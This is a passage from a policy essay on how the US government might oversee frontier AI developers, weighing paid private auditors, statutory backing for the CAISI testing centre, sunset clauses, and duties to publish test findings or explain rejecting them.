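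The main danger is that each developer would choose and pay the firm that checks it. Zoldan (2020) explains in *Delegation to Nonexperts* that critics of giving public power to private bodies worry that those bodies will use it for their own benefit. For the annual audits, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, but it lets the developer pay for the audit, so the auditor could still be afraid of losing a client.

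Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. In 2013 they reported that these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that broke pollution limits, and that the factories then polluted less. Rechecking is harder for AI, because nobody can measure a model's chance of helping an attacker as easily as smoke from a chimney. But the government could still assign AI verifiers at random and pay them from a levy on developers.

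The FRONTIER Act would instead require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This punishes leniency only after a failure has come to light, and the failures that matter most are rare.

The market for verifiers would also be very small. Suppose six developers are large enough to need a verifier and three firms share the work equally. Each firm would have two clients and would lose half its income from this work if one left. With only three firms, the government might also hesitate to revoke a licence. A short-staffed licensing office could come to depend on the verifiers, as the FAA depends on Boeing, which has regained the power to certify its own aircraft. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external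 auditors by the end of December 2026, with no system for licensing those auditors.

Private auditors would therefore protect oversight better from a hostile president than from the industry, at least while developers choose and pay them. The government would also still need officials capable of telling a good auditor from a lenient one.

### Building capacity before the next scare

Congress could also build up the government's expertise before deciding on strict rules. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that nobody knows what advanced AI systems will be able to do, and that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. A government that waits until the danger is obvious will have too few experts and may regulate badly or too harshly. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing for it.

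Winter and Bullock would put CAISI into statute with more money and a wider mandate. Developers would have to report safety information confidentially to the government, employees who disclosed serious dangers would have legal protection, and a reserve corps of private experts could advise in an emergency. Agencies could also update the definitions in the rules. To show why this is needed, Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill from 2024 that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

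The proposal is strongest on preparation, as the Chatham House paper was, and weaker on cost. Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is worth paying for, because so much depends on how AI turns out. That argument would justify nearly anything with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a finance minister decide whether to spend the next $100 million on testers, secure computers or something else.

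Spare capacity is also hard to defend in a year without a crisis. The Office of Financial Research watched for dangers that hadn't arrived, and it lost most of its staff. Regular, visible work might protect an AI body better. In November 2026 House Republicans introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and publicise ways to prevent them. The board would have no power to regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill would put the board inside the cybersecurity agency CISA, so the board might have to investigate its own parent agency, as the NTSB did before 1975.

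Leicht made a similar case for building institutions first in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). He thought advocates should have used the attention after ChatGPT to get testing institutes funded and written into law, because institutes provoke much less opposition than rules. UK AISI's growth supports his view on funding. A committee that disagrees about much else in AI policy approved Obernolte's bill unanimously, which suggests Leicht was right about opposition too. But CAISI's opponents in 2026 were mostly officials who wanted control of the testing, and industry's lack of opposition didn't protect the centre from them.

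Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them against its opponents. They cite a contract dispute in which, they say, the defence department misused emergency and supply-chain powers to punish Anthropic. Their main safeguard against overzealous regulators is oversight by Congress and the White House. Two months after their essay appeared, White House officials used their control over CAISI to stop it from publishing. Only oversight by Congress would have protected CAISI, and Congress had no law to enforce.

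### Should experts be hard to overrule?

One reason to protect experts from political changes is that a good laboratory takes a long time to build. If a government dismisses its testers in a quiet year, it can't replace them quickly in a crisis, when developers will be competing for the same people. Results are also more useful if testers measure successive models in comparable ways, which is difficult when each new minister changes the mandate.

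Companies also have an interest in stability. A developer plans data centres and training runs years in advance. If each president rewrites the rules, the developer has to prepare for several possible sets of rules or bet on one. Insulating a safety body from political control also makes a government's promises more believable, as it does with central banks.

The democratic objection is that voters lose control. Voters can find out which legislators voted for a bad law and remove them, but Zoldan writes that when an agency makes the same choice, voters may not know whom to blame, and legislators can take credit for dealing with the problem while the agency takes the criticism. He also reports a worry about liberty. Critics think the difficulty of getting a law through two chambers and past a president protects people from hasty government, whereas an agency can act with far fewer people's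 agreement.

Experts can also be wrong, and AI changes so quickly that a well-protected body might keep using methods that no longer measure anything important. Protecting a body from politicians also doesn't protect it from industry. AI evaluators often come from the companies they test and may hope to return. Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was too close to the power companies, and politicians had to abolish it and set up a better one. If the old regulator's founders had made it impossible to abolish, the power companies would have benefited most.

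Some of the decisions aren't technical. One test in the FRONTIER Act would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A laboratory can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and perhaps how much it would speed up medical research, but it has no special authority to say how much risk people should accept for such benefits.

But overruling experts doesn't necessarily put voters in charge. In June 2026, the people competing in private to influence the decision on Anthropic's models were mostly unelected officials and business leaders. Zoldan describes a Michigan committee with considerable power over environmental rules but limited expertise. He concludes that such bodies are even less accountable than expert agencies and more likely to make arbitrary decisions. Voters can't correct a minister who ignores good advice unless they find out what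 the advice was.

This is a reason to protect the testing and its publication more strongly than the power to forbid. An elected president has a good claim to decide whether a risk is worth taking, but a much weaker claim to decide what a test found or whether the public may know. Testing can't be fully separated from political decisions, because someone has to choose what to test. Britain made a political choice of this kind when it told its institute not to work on bias. A legislature could set the subjects and review them every few years.

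### Review dates, publication and reasons

Legislators often try to satisfy both sides with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless they renew it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would expire five years after it became law. If Trump signed it in early 2027, the centre would lose its statutory basis in early 2032, before the bill's last year of authorised funding ends. A commerce secretary could still keep the centre open by memo, as happens now.

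A sunset clause makes a safety body easier to end. Its opponents only have to block renewal in the House, in the Senate or with the president, whereas abolishing a permanent body takes both chambers and usually the president. Congress has kept renewing the FDA's drug fees because both the agency and the companies would suffer if the fees stopped. But even a law with business support can lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about threats, did so for a time in autumn 2025. In February 2026 Congress extended it only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

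Expiry dates work better for emergency powers than for testing centres. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order to restrict a model would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. A mistaken restriction would therefore end unless somebody defended it again. Congress could instead give the testing centre a review date, with an outside evaluation and public hearings, and let it continue if legislators were too busy or divided to vote.

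Mandatory publication is easier to reconcile with democracy because it informs voters without taking a decision away from anyone they elected. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary within, say, 60 days of a model's release and to send the secret details to congressional committees. An official who wanted to suppress a finding would then have to break the law or persuade the committees that the whole summary was secret.

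Testing is voluntary under this rule, so a developer that feared a bad published result could refuse the test. Gottheimer's bill would make access compulsory, but it gives the testing to an intelligence agency that is used to working in secret. None of these bills appears to combine compulsory access with a duty on the government's testers to publish.

A duty to follow or explain would leave decisions with elected politicians and the people they appoint, but make them give reasons for rejecting a finding. Under Britain's climate law, ministers can meet such a duty and still reject the advice. Timing would be a bigger problem for AI. If a secretary had 90 days to reply, as with the NTSB's recommendations, a developer could release a model long before the reply came. The reply would have to come before launch for a model awaiting release, and within a few days for an emergency restriction.

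The duty should also apply when the government does nothing. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act must state its basis, but the summary from Trahan's office mentions no duty for the secretary to answer a verifier after rejecting its warning. The secretary could therefore let a dangerous model go ahead without giving a reason.

If a follow-or-explain rule had been in force in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to say what CAISI had found about Fable 5 and why the department restricted the model. Congress could then have compared Kessler's account with Anthropic's. But officials might still have classified the important parts or written a few vague lines. CAISI's staff might also have softened an awkward finding to avoid a public quarrel with the department that employs them.
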